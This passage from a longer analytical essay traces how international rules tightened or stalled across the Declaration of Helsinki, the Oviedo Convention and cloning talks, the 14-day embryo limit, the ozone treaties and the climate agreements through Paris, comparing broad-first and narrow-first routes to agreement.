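In April 1999 the association rejected a draft that would have loosened the rule. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called that draft an "insidious assault on research ethics" in its *Letter on New Version of Declaration of Helsinki*. The 2000 text instead allowed a placebo only where no proven treatment existed, and added that participants should have access after the study to the best methods it identified.

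Forster, Emanuel and Grady (2001) argued against the new paragraph. They reasoned that every society decides which treatments it will pay for, so its citizens have no right to the others, and withholding one of those from a patient does not wrong that patient. They added that a trial using a treatment the country will never buy may produce results it cannot use. All three worked at the National Institutes of Health, the US agency that had helped to fund the disputed trials. Their argument depends on whether taking part in a trial gives a person a claim on the researchers that other citizens do not have. They allowed that it might, since they welcomed the rule on access after a trial and complained only that nobody had said who should pay.

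The association retreated within two years. It added a note on placebos in 2002 and one on later access in 2004 (both in World Medical Association, 2004), and it has kept changing the paragraphs on both subjects.

| Version | Placebo where a proven treatment exists | Care after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Controls should also get the best proven method | No duty |
| 2000 | Not acceptable | Every patient should have access to the best methods the study identifies |
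| Notes of 2002 and 2004 | Acceptable for compelling scientific reasons, or for a minor condition with no added risk of serious harm | The protocol must describe access to the treatment or to "other appropriate care" |
| 2008 | Acceptable only for compelling scientific reasons and with no risk of serious or irreversible harm | Patients are entitled to share in the benefits, for example through access |
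| 2013 | Similar, but only the additional risk from missing the best treatment counts | Sponsors, researchers and governments should provide access for those who still need the treatment |
| 2024 | As in 2013 | Sponsors and researchers must arrange access in advance, but a committee can approve exceptions |

The 2002 note was the loosest, because a good scientific reason was enough, with no stated limit on harm. The 2008 text restored a limit but not the rule of 2000. Opinions differ on the later changes to post-trial care. Dal-Ré and colleagues called the 2013 revision a step in the wrong direction because it narrowed participants' share in the benefits (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Declaration of Helsinki revisions weaken patient protections, researchers say*, 2014). Palacios welcomed the same revision for involving governments, since long-term treatment is far more than an individual researcher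 can provide (*Post-trial access and the new version of the Declaration of Helsinki*, 2013).

### The FDA walks away

In April 2008 the FDA dropped the Declaration from its rule on foreign trials that companies run without first seeking its permission. The old rule required these trials to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration or the host country's law, whichever protected people better. The new rule, explained in the FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), requires Good Clinical Practice, a standard for designing, running, monitoring and recording trials to keep the data credible and protect subjects' rights and safety. The standard includes informed consent and prior approval by an independent ethics committee. The FDA must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site.

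The FDA gave several reasons. Good Clinical Practice describes each party's duties in more detail than the Declaration and does more to ensure data quality. The agency could not endorse the 2000 version of the Declaration because the placebo paragraph conflicted with the American legal standard of "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Care after a trial was a health policy question outside the agency's role. The association could also change the Declaration at any time without asking the FDA.

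Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* described the change as the end of a long FDA campaign to weaken the Declaration. Other critics complained to the FDA that Good Clinical Practice has no rules on conflicts of interest or on publishing results, and the agency replied that other American laws deal with these.

The Declaration grew stricter and its most powerful adherent, the FDA, later left, but the dates complicate the link between the two. The FDA had never adopted the 1996 or 2000 versions, so the stricter text of 2000 did not change the protections it had already accepted. The 1989 text in its own regulations also promised control patients the best proven treatment. The agency accepted that sentence while it was vague, and objected once the World Medical Association clarified it. The association softened the placebo paragraph in 2002, yet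 in June 2004 the FDA still proposed to drop the Declaration. In its final rule of 2008, the agency rejected the 1989 version, the current one and "some other future or past version".

The FDA's wish to control its own rules therefore explains part of the break. It even wrote its own definition of Good Clinical Practice into its regulation instead of incorporating the international guideline. But the FDA would have had less reason to fear the Declaration's next revision if it had liked the direction of the changes. The dispute over strictness probably determined when the FDA dropped the Declaration, while its lack of control over revisions made it unwilling to keep any version.

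The losses in the United States were also limited. The new rule includes consent and independent review, the main gains of 1964 and 1975, and the American Medical Association remained a member of the World Medical Association. The episode suggests that a powerful country can refuse new duties while keeping the old ones, which is a smaller loss than the collapse of the whole agreement.

Good Clinical Practice is an example of the narrow-first route. Drug regulators and manufacturers from the United States, the European Union and Japan wrote the international guideline, which the FDA adopted as guidance in 1997. At the time of the 2008 rule, only 27 countries took part in the process, while the World Medical Association had 82 national associations as members. But those 27 countries held the largest drug markets, and a company that ignores their standard cannot easily sell there. The Declaration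 never had an excludable benefit like market access to offer. The guideline's first principle traces its ethics to the Declaration, so the narrow standard took much of its content from the broad one and added inspection.

### Does constant revision weaken the text?

Ezekiel Emanuel, one of the three critics of the 2000 text, thinks the association has revised the Declaration too often. While its members were preparing the 2013 version, he told them that a statement of ethical principles should not keep changing. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, lists nine faults he found in the text, including contradictions, repetition and excessive detail. He proposes a short list of universal minimum standards, with interpretation left to other documents. Disagreement grew as the Declaration became more procedural, and by 2007 Goodyear and colleagues thought it risked being "neither code nor commentary".

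Laws that refer to the Declaration give this criticism some support. The FDA's rule cited the 1989 version for almost two decades, and the European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials cited the 1996 version although a newer one existed. Revising the Declaration does not automatically change laws that cite an earlier version, so the association can tighten its text without tightening what regulators require. The FDA said that rewriting its regulation after each revision would be a burden.

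Other scholars, such as Ehni and Wiesing, hold that the Declaration has to keep up with changes in medical research. Trial registration is an example, since the drafters in 1964 could not have foreseen public databases of trials. The way the association made its changes also caused some of the trouble. In 2000 a committee of four produced the text, and outsiders had two weeks to comment on the final draft. For the 2024 version, a working group from 19 countries held two rounds of public comment, and 110 partners took part, according to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* (2024).

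The damage to the Declaration's standing also looks smaller than Emanuel feared. The main rival guidelines still refer to it, and so does the European regulation that replaced the 2001 directive. Researchers also cite the newest version, though doing so can require little of them. The protocol of the Dutch *RECLAIM adaptive platform trial for the evaluation of treatments*, which tests drugs for lasting illness after COVID-19, affirms the principles of October 2024. It also states that the researchers made no provision for access to the drugs after the trial. An ethics committee approved the trial, and the 2024 text allows such exceptions if a committee approves them.

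## The Oviedo Convention and the limits on embryo research

The World Medical Association could revise its Declaration eight times because no government had to agree. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states and has since written a convention on AI, chose to bind governments instead. In April 1997 it opened the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain. Hamran (2015), in *Overview of the Bioethics Convention and its protocols*, calls it the first binding international treaty on bioethics.

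The convention has 38 articles on patients' consent, genetics, research and organ donation. Its drafters wrote broad rules and left the details to later protocols. It covers a wide range of subjects but has a narrow membership, though states outside Europe can also join.

Two articles of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) matter most for embryos. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genes of any descendants. Article 18 forbids the creation of embryos for research. It lets each state decide whether to allow research on other embryos, such as those left over from fertility treatment, and requires only that states allowing it give the embryos "adequate protection".

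### Who joined and who stayed out

By November 2025, 31 states had ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), up from the 29 Hamran counted ten years earlier. The two additions are Andorra and Armenia, for which the treaty took effect in February 2026. Six states, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, signed but never ratified. Britain, Germany, Russia, the United States, Japan and Canada never signed, and no state from outside the Council of Europe has joined.

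Hamran, following the legal scholar Roberto Andorno, writes that Britain thought the convention too restrictive and Germany thought it too permissive. British ministers gave Parliament a blander reason for not signing, with one saying in 2004 that the treaty covered issues on which domestic policy was still unsettled (Hansard (2004)). Article 18 was still an obstacle, because British law already let licensed researchers create embryos. Legislation in 2001 extended this to cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, and the UK government later cited that legislation as a sign of the country's leadership in the field. But the convention lets a state exempt a law already in force when it joins, so Britain could probably have signed with a reservation to Article 18, and the clash over embryos cannot be the whole explanation.

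German critics objected most to a clause that allows research on people who cannot consent, under strict conditions, even when it will not benefit them. In July 2005 a parliamentary commission held a public hearing in Tübingen on whether to sign (transcript in Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll 41. Sitzung*, 2005). The chairman, René Röspel, described the choice that had divided Germans from the start. Germany could sign to secure a minimum standard across Europe, or refuse because signing might begin to lower its own higher standards. Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former justice minister, favored refusing, but she admitted that large parts of German law did not yet meet the convention's minimum and wanted parliament to improve them without signing.

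Most German ethicists and lawyers think the harshest criticism of the convention is wrong, according to *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a summary by the German bioethics reference centre DRZE. The convention expressly allows its parties to protect people more strictly than it requires, so signing would not have obliged Germany to weaken its own protections. The critics must therefore have feared what later governments would do once a lower European standard was respectable.

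No change to the embryo rules could have satisfied both Britain and Germany, since a looser text would have suited Britain but confirmed the German suspicion. A treaty on fewer subjects might have done better, because a government that cannot accept one article of the Convention has to stay out of the other 37 as well or argue for an exemption.

States that joined used reservations to keep their own laws. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* shows that seven parties entered reservations to the same article, which limits the removal of bone marrow and similar tissue from people who cannot consent. Denmark wanted to keep allowing a child to donate to a dying parent. Armenia exempted a law that lets parents with three children of the same sex choose the sex of the next. No party has entered a reservation to Article 13 or Article 18. The members' laws probably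 matched those articles already, in which case the treaty required them to change little on embryos and genes.

### Four protocols, each with fewer members

The Council of Europe has added four protocols. Each needed only five ratifications to take effect.

| Text | Opened for signature | In force | Ratifications by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | April 1997 | December 1999 | 31 |
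| Ban on cloning human beings | January 1998 | March 2001 | 24 |
| Organ and tissue transplants | January 2002 | May 2006 | 15 |
| Biomedical research | January 2005 | September 2007 | 13 |
| Genetic testing for health purposes | November 2008 | July 2018 | 6 |

The convention grew stronger on paper, but each addition bound fewer states than the one before. The protocol on genetic testing took almost ten years to get five ratifications. In 2015 Hamran expected a fifth protocol, on people with mental disorders, but ten years later the chart still listed four.

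The cloning protocol came fastest because Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Days before the signing ceremony the following January, Chicago physicist Richard Seed said he would clone a child within two years. Nineteen states signed on the first day, according to the Associated Press' *European countries sign ban on human cloning*. The protocol requires its parties to outlaw the creation of a person genetically identical to another, but it specifies no penalty for states that don't.

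Its drafters also avoided the hardest question by leaving "human being" undefined. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it took the term to mean only someone who has been born, a reading that allows scientists to clone embryos for research.

Only signatories of the convention may sign the protocol banning cloning, and this rule kept out at least one willing country. In 1999 Baroness Hayman, a British health minister, told the House of Lords that the government fully supported the protocol's principle. Britain could not sign it, however, because the government was still consulting on parts of the convention unrelated to cloning (Hansard (1999)).

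### Article 13 after the first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. China was not a party to the convention, and no other treaty forbade what he had done. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison under domestic law.

The convention provides for regular re-examination of its articles, and its bioethics committee issued a statement on gene editing in 2015. The committee began re-examining Article 13 in November 2020 and decided in June 2021 not to revise it (Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* (2021)). A year later, its successor adopted clarifications (Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022)). Under these clarifications, the article applies to research as well as treatment, and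 nobody may use an edited embryo, egg or sperm to start a pregnancy. Scientists may edit embryos in the laboratory if an ethics body or regulator approves.

The review left the ban unchanged, which has some value when a new technique has just made the banned act feasible. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because Britain and Germany, which never signed, also ban heritable editing in their national laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022). Also, no large group of patients or companies was demanding a looser ban. Outside Europe, the main international text is a set of non-binding recommendations that the World Health Organization published in 2021.

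The Council of Europe's plan for 2026 to 2030 starts with better implementation of the existing convention, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts new Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine*.

### The cloning treaty that failed

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies. This was a good starting point for a broad-first agreement, since every government that spoke on the matter opposed the practice. The two countries left out the cloning of embryos for research because they saw that a wider ban would not win agreement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Under their proposal, states would ban the cloning of babies first and negotiate on the rest later.

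Spain, Costa Rica, the United States and others wanted to ban all human cloning at once. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2002) records the debate. Christian Much, the German delegate, argued that this "all or nothing" approach helped only two doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, who were already promising a cloned baby within a year or two. He told a reporter that states should not "hold one good idea hostage to a second good idea" on which they disagreed (UN Wire's *Cloning*). Liechtenstein's delegate added that a cloning treaty had to include every state where such experiments were likely. Many of those states would reject a total ban, which would leave unethical researchers free to work there.

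Costa Rica's delegate answered that a treaty implicitly permits whatever it leaves out. He said that if the United Nations banned only one form of cloning, governments and companies would conclude that the other was acceptable. He regarded the other form as worse in one respect, because researchers create the embryos in order to destroy them. According to a United Nations press summary, the American delegate argued that where laboratories may lawfully clone embryos, the authorities would find it hard to stop someone from implanting one.

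Both arguments against the partial ban have some force. States could have addressed the American worry with licences and inspections, as Britain does, but the Costa Rican objection left no room for compromise. A government that believes an embryo has full human rights loses something by signing a treaty that leaves the destruction of embryos to be dealt with later.

In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The proposal for a total ban had 45 sponsors, but few apart from the United States, Italy and Spain had much embryo research to give up. The rival, narrower proposal had only 14, including Britain, China, Japan and Sweden.

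States gave up on a treaty in 2004 and settled for a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning of any kind, but only "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life (United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005)). That wording lets each government decide which kinds do. The United States and Germany voted for the declaration. Britain, China, France, India, Japan and South Korea voted against it, as did Spain, which had introduced the proposal for a total ban in 2002.

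The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning said the declaration would change nothing in their laboratories. The push to ban research cloning as well therefore prevented the binding ban on cloning babies that every country would have accepted. The loss has been small so far, because nobody has yet shown that they cloned a baby. A binding ban would also have had little depth, since no government wanted to clone babies.

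### How the 14-day limit spread

Embryo research has a third kind of rule, which no international conference negotiated. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in Oldham in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules. In 1984 the committee recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979, but the United States did not make it law.

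Parliament put the limit into law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. Researchers need a licence from a public authority, which inspects their laboratories. Breaking the limit is a crime. The UK government describes the act as the first regulatory framework of its kind in the world.

At least a dozen other countries copied the 14-day limit into law, including Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Spain. In China and the United States, it appears in ethical or scientific guidelines. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, included it in its guidelines, which reached scientists in countries with no law on the subject. Switzerland chose a stricter limit of seven days, while Germany and Italy prohibit destructive research on embryos altogether.

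For 25 years the 14-day limit had almost no depth, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week and so gave up almost nothing by obeying it. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change the limit began almost as soon as it started to constrain research.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited research. It did not endorse such work, but called for public discussion in each country and said that a special review could consider individual projects where the public and the law supported them. The change mattered more where the limit rested on guidelines alone, since it altered no statute. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a 28-day limit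 in 2023, and the British regulator did the same in November 2024. Neither can make the change itself, because an act of parliament sets the limit in both countries.

Scientists have meanwhile learned to use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. Most of the 14-day laws concern embryos from fertilised eggs, and it is often unclear whether they cover these structures.

### Why a copied rule outran a treaty

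The 14-day limit reached most of the leading countries in embryo research, including China and the United States, which the Oviedo Convention never did. A government could adopt the limit whenever it chose, without waiting for others or accepting rules on organ donation or consent. It could also change the number of days, as Switzerland did.

The limit also benefited the people it restrained. Scientists who accepted it got legal permission to work on embryos up to day 14, and politicians who wanted the research got a rule they could defend to voters. Laboratories got no comparable benefit from Article 18. The limit therefore spread mainly among countries already inclined to allow embryo research, so its spread is weak evidence about whether governments that want no limit at all would adopt one.

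A rule that countries copy from one another is easier to undo than one set by treaty. Any parliament can extend the 14-day limit to 28 days without consulting the others, and if Britain did so first, the countries that followed it in the 1990s and 2000s might well follow again. The parties to the convention can amend Article 13 only together, though each is free to leave. None has left, and Article 13 survived the pressure from gene editing, but it has never faced the kind of demand from working scientists that the 14-day limit has faced since 2016.

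## The ozone treaties

The ozone treaties, like the Oviedo Convention, began with a general text and gained specific duties later, but almost every state has accepted the additions.

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, rise to that height, break apart and destroy ozone. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway soon restricted CFC spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, would accept only a limit on new production capacity.

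Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contains no limits. Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, share data and cooperate in research. The same conference called for new talks on a CFC protocol, with a target date of 1987, and negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Few states had ratified the Convention by then. It took effect only on 22 September 1988, according to *United Nations* (1993), a reprint of later changes to the Protocol.

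### What the ozone hole contributed

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than 30 percent since the 1960s. The discovery of the ozone hole therefore played no part in the Convention. Its effect on the Protocol is harder to judge. The hole alarmed the public, but scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that, for this reason, the negotiators did not take the hole into account.

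Two weeks after the Montreal conference, researchers who had flown aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole published strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. The hole probably influenced the later cuts more than the first ones.

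### From a freeze to a ban

The 1987 text, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used in many fire extinguishers. It limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. To calculate its totals, each state multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by a factor for how much ozone that chemical destroys. The factor is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113, so a state that gives up ten tonnes of CFC-113 can keep eight more tonnes of CFC-11. Governments could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace.

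Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. The last cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Industrial countries had to freeze their halon consumption but not cut it.

The parties brought the CFC deadlines forward in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the London changes, and the amended text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes the Copenhagen ones.

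| Limits on CFC consumption in industrial countries | Half of the 1986 level or less | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | July 1998 | No date |
| London, 1990 | January 1995 | January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | January 1994 (25 percent) | January 1996 |

Within five years, the parties had replaced their promise to halve CFC consumption by 1998 with a promise to end it by 1996, except for uses they agree are essential. Halon consumption had to end by 1994. The parties also added chemicals missing from the original treaty, including carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage and had served as temporary substitutes for CFCs, must be phased out by 2030.

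### Tightening without new ratifications

The speed came partly from a procedure called adjustment. Since 1990, expert panels have reported at least every four years on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Any party can use their findings to propose stricter limits, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet. If the parties can't reach consensus, the 1987 text allows a two-thirds majority to decide, provided that it represents at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

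Bodansky and Diringer describe this procedure as a way to tighten controls as evidence changes. The parties have never needed to vote, but the option presumably made blocking less attractive. In London they replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing and industrial countries, which gave poorer members more say.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1990 London meeting adopted both. The London adjustments bound all parties from March 1991. The London Amendment took effect in August 1992 for the states that had ratified it, according to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*.

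### Bringing in the outsiders

The negotiators first had to stop large consumers from waiting for one another to ratify. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, the Protocol could take effect only when at least 11 ratifying states, or groups such as the European Community, accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. A large consumer that ratified early therefore ran little risk of cutting its consumption alone, and small consumers could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. The Protocol took effect on time in January 1989 with 29 states and the Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption, according to Gilligan.

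The Protocol then put non-members at a disadvantage by restricting their trade with members. Members had a year to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members. From 1993, developing members could not export these chemicals to non-members, and industrial members had to count such exports towards their own consumption limits. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members. A non-member was exempt from the import bans if it showed the parties that it kept to the limits and submitted its data. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* shows that the parties later extended the import ban to further groups of chemicals.

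Treaty members could not keep outsiders from benefiting from a healthier ozone layer, but they could refuse to sell to them or buy from them. The threat was believable because members made up most of the market, and those with their own factories lost little by refusing outsiders' CFCs.

Developing countries got ten more years to meet each limit as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. For a country of a billion people, the ceiling was 300,000 tonnes a year, about what the United States used in 1986.

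This was not enough for China and India, which had 35 percent of the world's people. According to Laurens and colleagues, they refused to ratify because the text promised no money or technology. The 1987 text only committed the parties to "facilitate" aid. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. A committee with equal numbers from rich and poor countries runs it. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

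### The Kigali Amendment

Industry replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). After seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit HFCs too. Industrial countries must cut production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut by 80 percent by 2045, and a smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, by 85 percent by 2047.

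The amendment took effect in January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They include China, India and the United States. The amendment's ban on trade with non-parties starts only in 2033, so the states that have joined so far faced no immediate trade penalty for staying out. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year's fall is weak evidence, but almost all parties have met their first targets.

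Money may become harder to find. The Protocol's expert panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat calls this adequate, though it is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure.

### Good design or an easy problem

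The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), emphasizes how favourable the economics were. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States alone made the Protocol's cuts, Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. If other countries made the cuts too, the gain would be about $3.6 trillion. A government that believed these figures would have made the cuts without a treaty. A small number of chemical companies also made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the same companies could sell the substitutes.

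These facts explain why the United States pressed for cuts. They also fit the claim by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that the Protocol was shallow at first because emissions fell before states ratified it. They explain less about why other states joined later. China and India cared more about affordable refrigerators and refused to join until the Fund existed. Barrett himself attributes much of the wide membership to the trade limits. Substitutes for many uses were not on sale in 1987, and Benedick argued that companies developed them because the Protocol's limits guaranteed a market.

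Good design alone does not explain the ozone treaties' success either, since climate negotiators copied the convention-and-protocol form in the 1990s with much poorer results. The favourable economics probably account for most of the industrial countries' early cuts, while the design accounts for much of the speed of the later cuts and for the near-universal membership. Kigali is a partial test of the design, because the benefit of slower warming is spread over the whole world and no country gains much by cutting HFCs on its own. Most states joined anyway, which counts in favour of the design, though chemical companies again had replacements to sell.

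### Emissions and recovery

The Ozone Secretariat reports that states have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The concentration of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Scientists are due to publish the next assessment at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

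The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in over two decades (WMO (2026)), and the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA (2026)) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. One of NOAA's scientific partners estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

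The remaining emissions come largely from gaps in the rules and in reporting. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although production was supposed to have ended. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the finding became public. The air also contains more HFC-23, a by-product of making other chemicals, than countries' reports can explain. At their November 2026 meeting the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged states to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on better licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade.

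A legal exemption may matter more. The 1987 definition of production did not exempt feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, but the parties later added an exemption. They assumed that little feedstock would escape and that its use would decline, but its use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Eos' *repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, partly because companies use these chemicals to make substitutes for CFCs. Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 percent leaks out, compared with 0.5 percent in earlier projections, and that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

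### Broad first or narrow first

The Vienna Convention was open to any state and required very little, but it still had too few members to take effect when negotiators adopted the Protocol. The Protocol's strict terms therefore did not grow out of a large membership that had learned to trust the Convention's institutions. The Convention contributed mainly by keeping the negotiations going and setting a date for them.

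The Protocol began with few members and covered only eight chemicals, but those members already accounted for a large share of consumption. The only countries missing were those whose consumption was likely to grow fastest, and money and trade limits brought them in. This is closer to the narrow-first route than to the broad-first one, but an important condition was that the founders already did most of the damage.

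At their 1990 London meeting, the parties agreed both to end CFC use and to create the Fund. This also differed from the usual narrow-first plan, in which members settle a strict standard and admit others later. The new members got later deadlines and help with the cost, so the founders did not have to loosen their own limits to admit them.

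## The climate agreements since 1992

Governments negotiating over greenhouse gases copied the form of the ozone treaties, a general convention followed by a protocol with binding limits. They agreed on limits within five years. But the two largest emitters, the United States and China, never accepted binding limits, and since 2009 the parties have relied on pledges that each government writes for itself.

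### From an aim to binding targets

Almost every state joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. It obliges all of them to report on their emissions and climate policies. The industrial countries also accepted a return to their 1990 level of emissions, but only as an "aim". Bodansky and Diringer describe the text as a compromise between governments that wanted binding targets and governments that preferred "pledge and review", under which each country sets its own effort and reports on it to the others. The convention required the parties to consider at their first conference whether these commitments were adequate.

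That conference met in Berlin in 1995. The parties decided that the commitments were inadequate and that developing countries would take on no new ones. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 therefore set binding limits for industrial countries only, and China and India joined without targets. The industrial countries together promised to bring their average emissions over 2008 to 2012 about 5 percent below the 1990 level.

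The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Five months before the Protocol was adopted, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it. The Protocol could take effect only if industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Without the United States, Russia could block it by refusing to ratify. Russia ratified in 2004, and the Protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Russia gave up very little, because its target was its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed.

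Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, and it left a year later. Japan, Russia and New Zealand accepted no targets for the protocol's second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the other states' targets took legal effect on the last day of that period.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 states that stayed in the Protocol had met their targets for the first period, nine of them only by buying emission credits from abroad. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this high compliance. Some states had easy targets and one that could not comply left, so compliance among those that remained shows little about how much the Protocol changed.

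In 2010, Bodansky and Diringer suspected that the parties had tried to tighten the agreement too quickly, before states had come to trust it. The parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol only three years after the convention took effect, and its targets covered whole economies and several greenhouse gases from the start. The parties also never revised the division between rich and developing countries, although some developing countries were growing fast.

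The point about speed is hard to reconcile with the ozone treaties, since negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol only two years after the Vienna Convention. Bodansky and Diringer rank another reason first, that many important governments had done little at home and were unwilling to promise much abroad. That fits the American case better, because the Senate objected to the exemption for developing countries, and a few more years of meetings would not have removed it.

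### Copenhagen and Paris

Several governments with Kyoto targets refused to accept new ones unless the United States and the large developing countries also made commitments. Most parties expected the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 to produce a binding agreement that covered everyone. The formal negotiations did not produce one, and a group of heads of government instead wrote the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text that the conference did not adopt. The accord was not binding, but more than 80 countries, including every major economy, made pledges under it. The parties had returned to the pledge-and-review system they had set aside in 1995, and the pledges covered far more of the world's emissions than Kyoto's targets did.

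The Paris Agreement of December 2015 turned this practice into a treaty. Its main legal duties concern procedure:

- Each party must prepare a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution or NDC, and submit a new one every five years.
- It must pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving the pledge.
- It must report regularly on its emissions and its progress.
- Rich countries must help to finance action in poorer ones.

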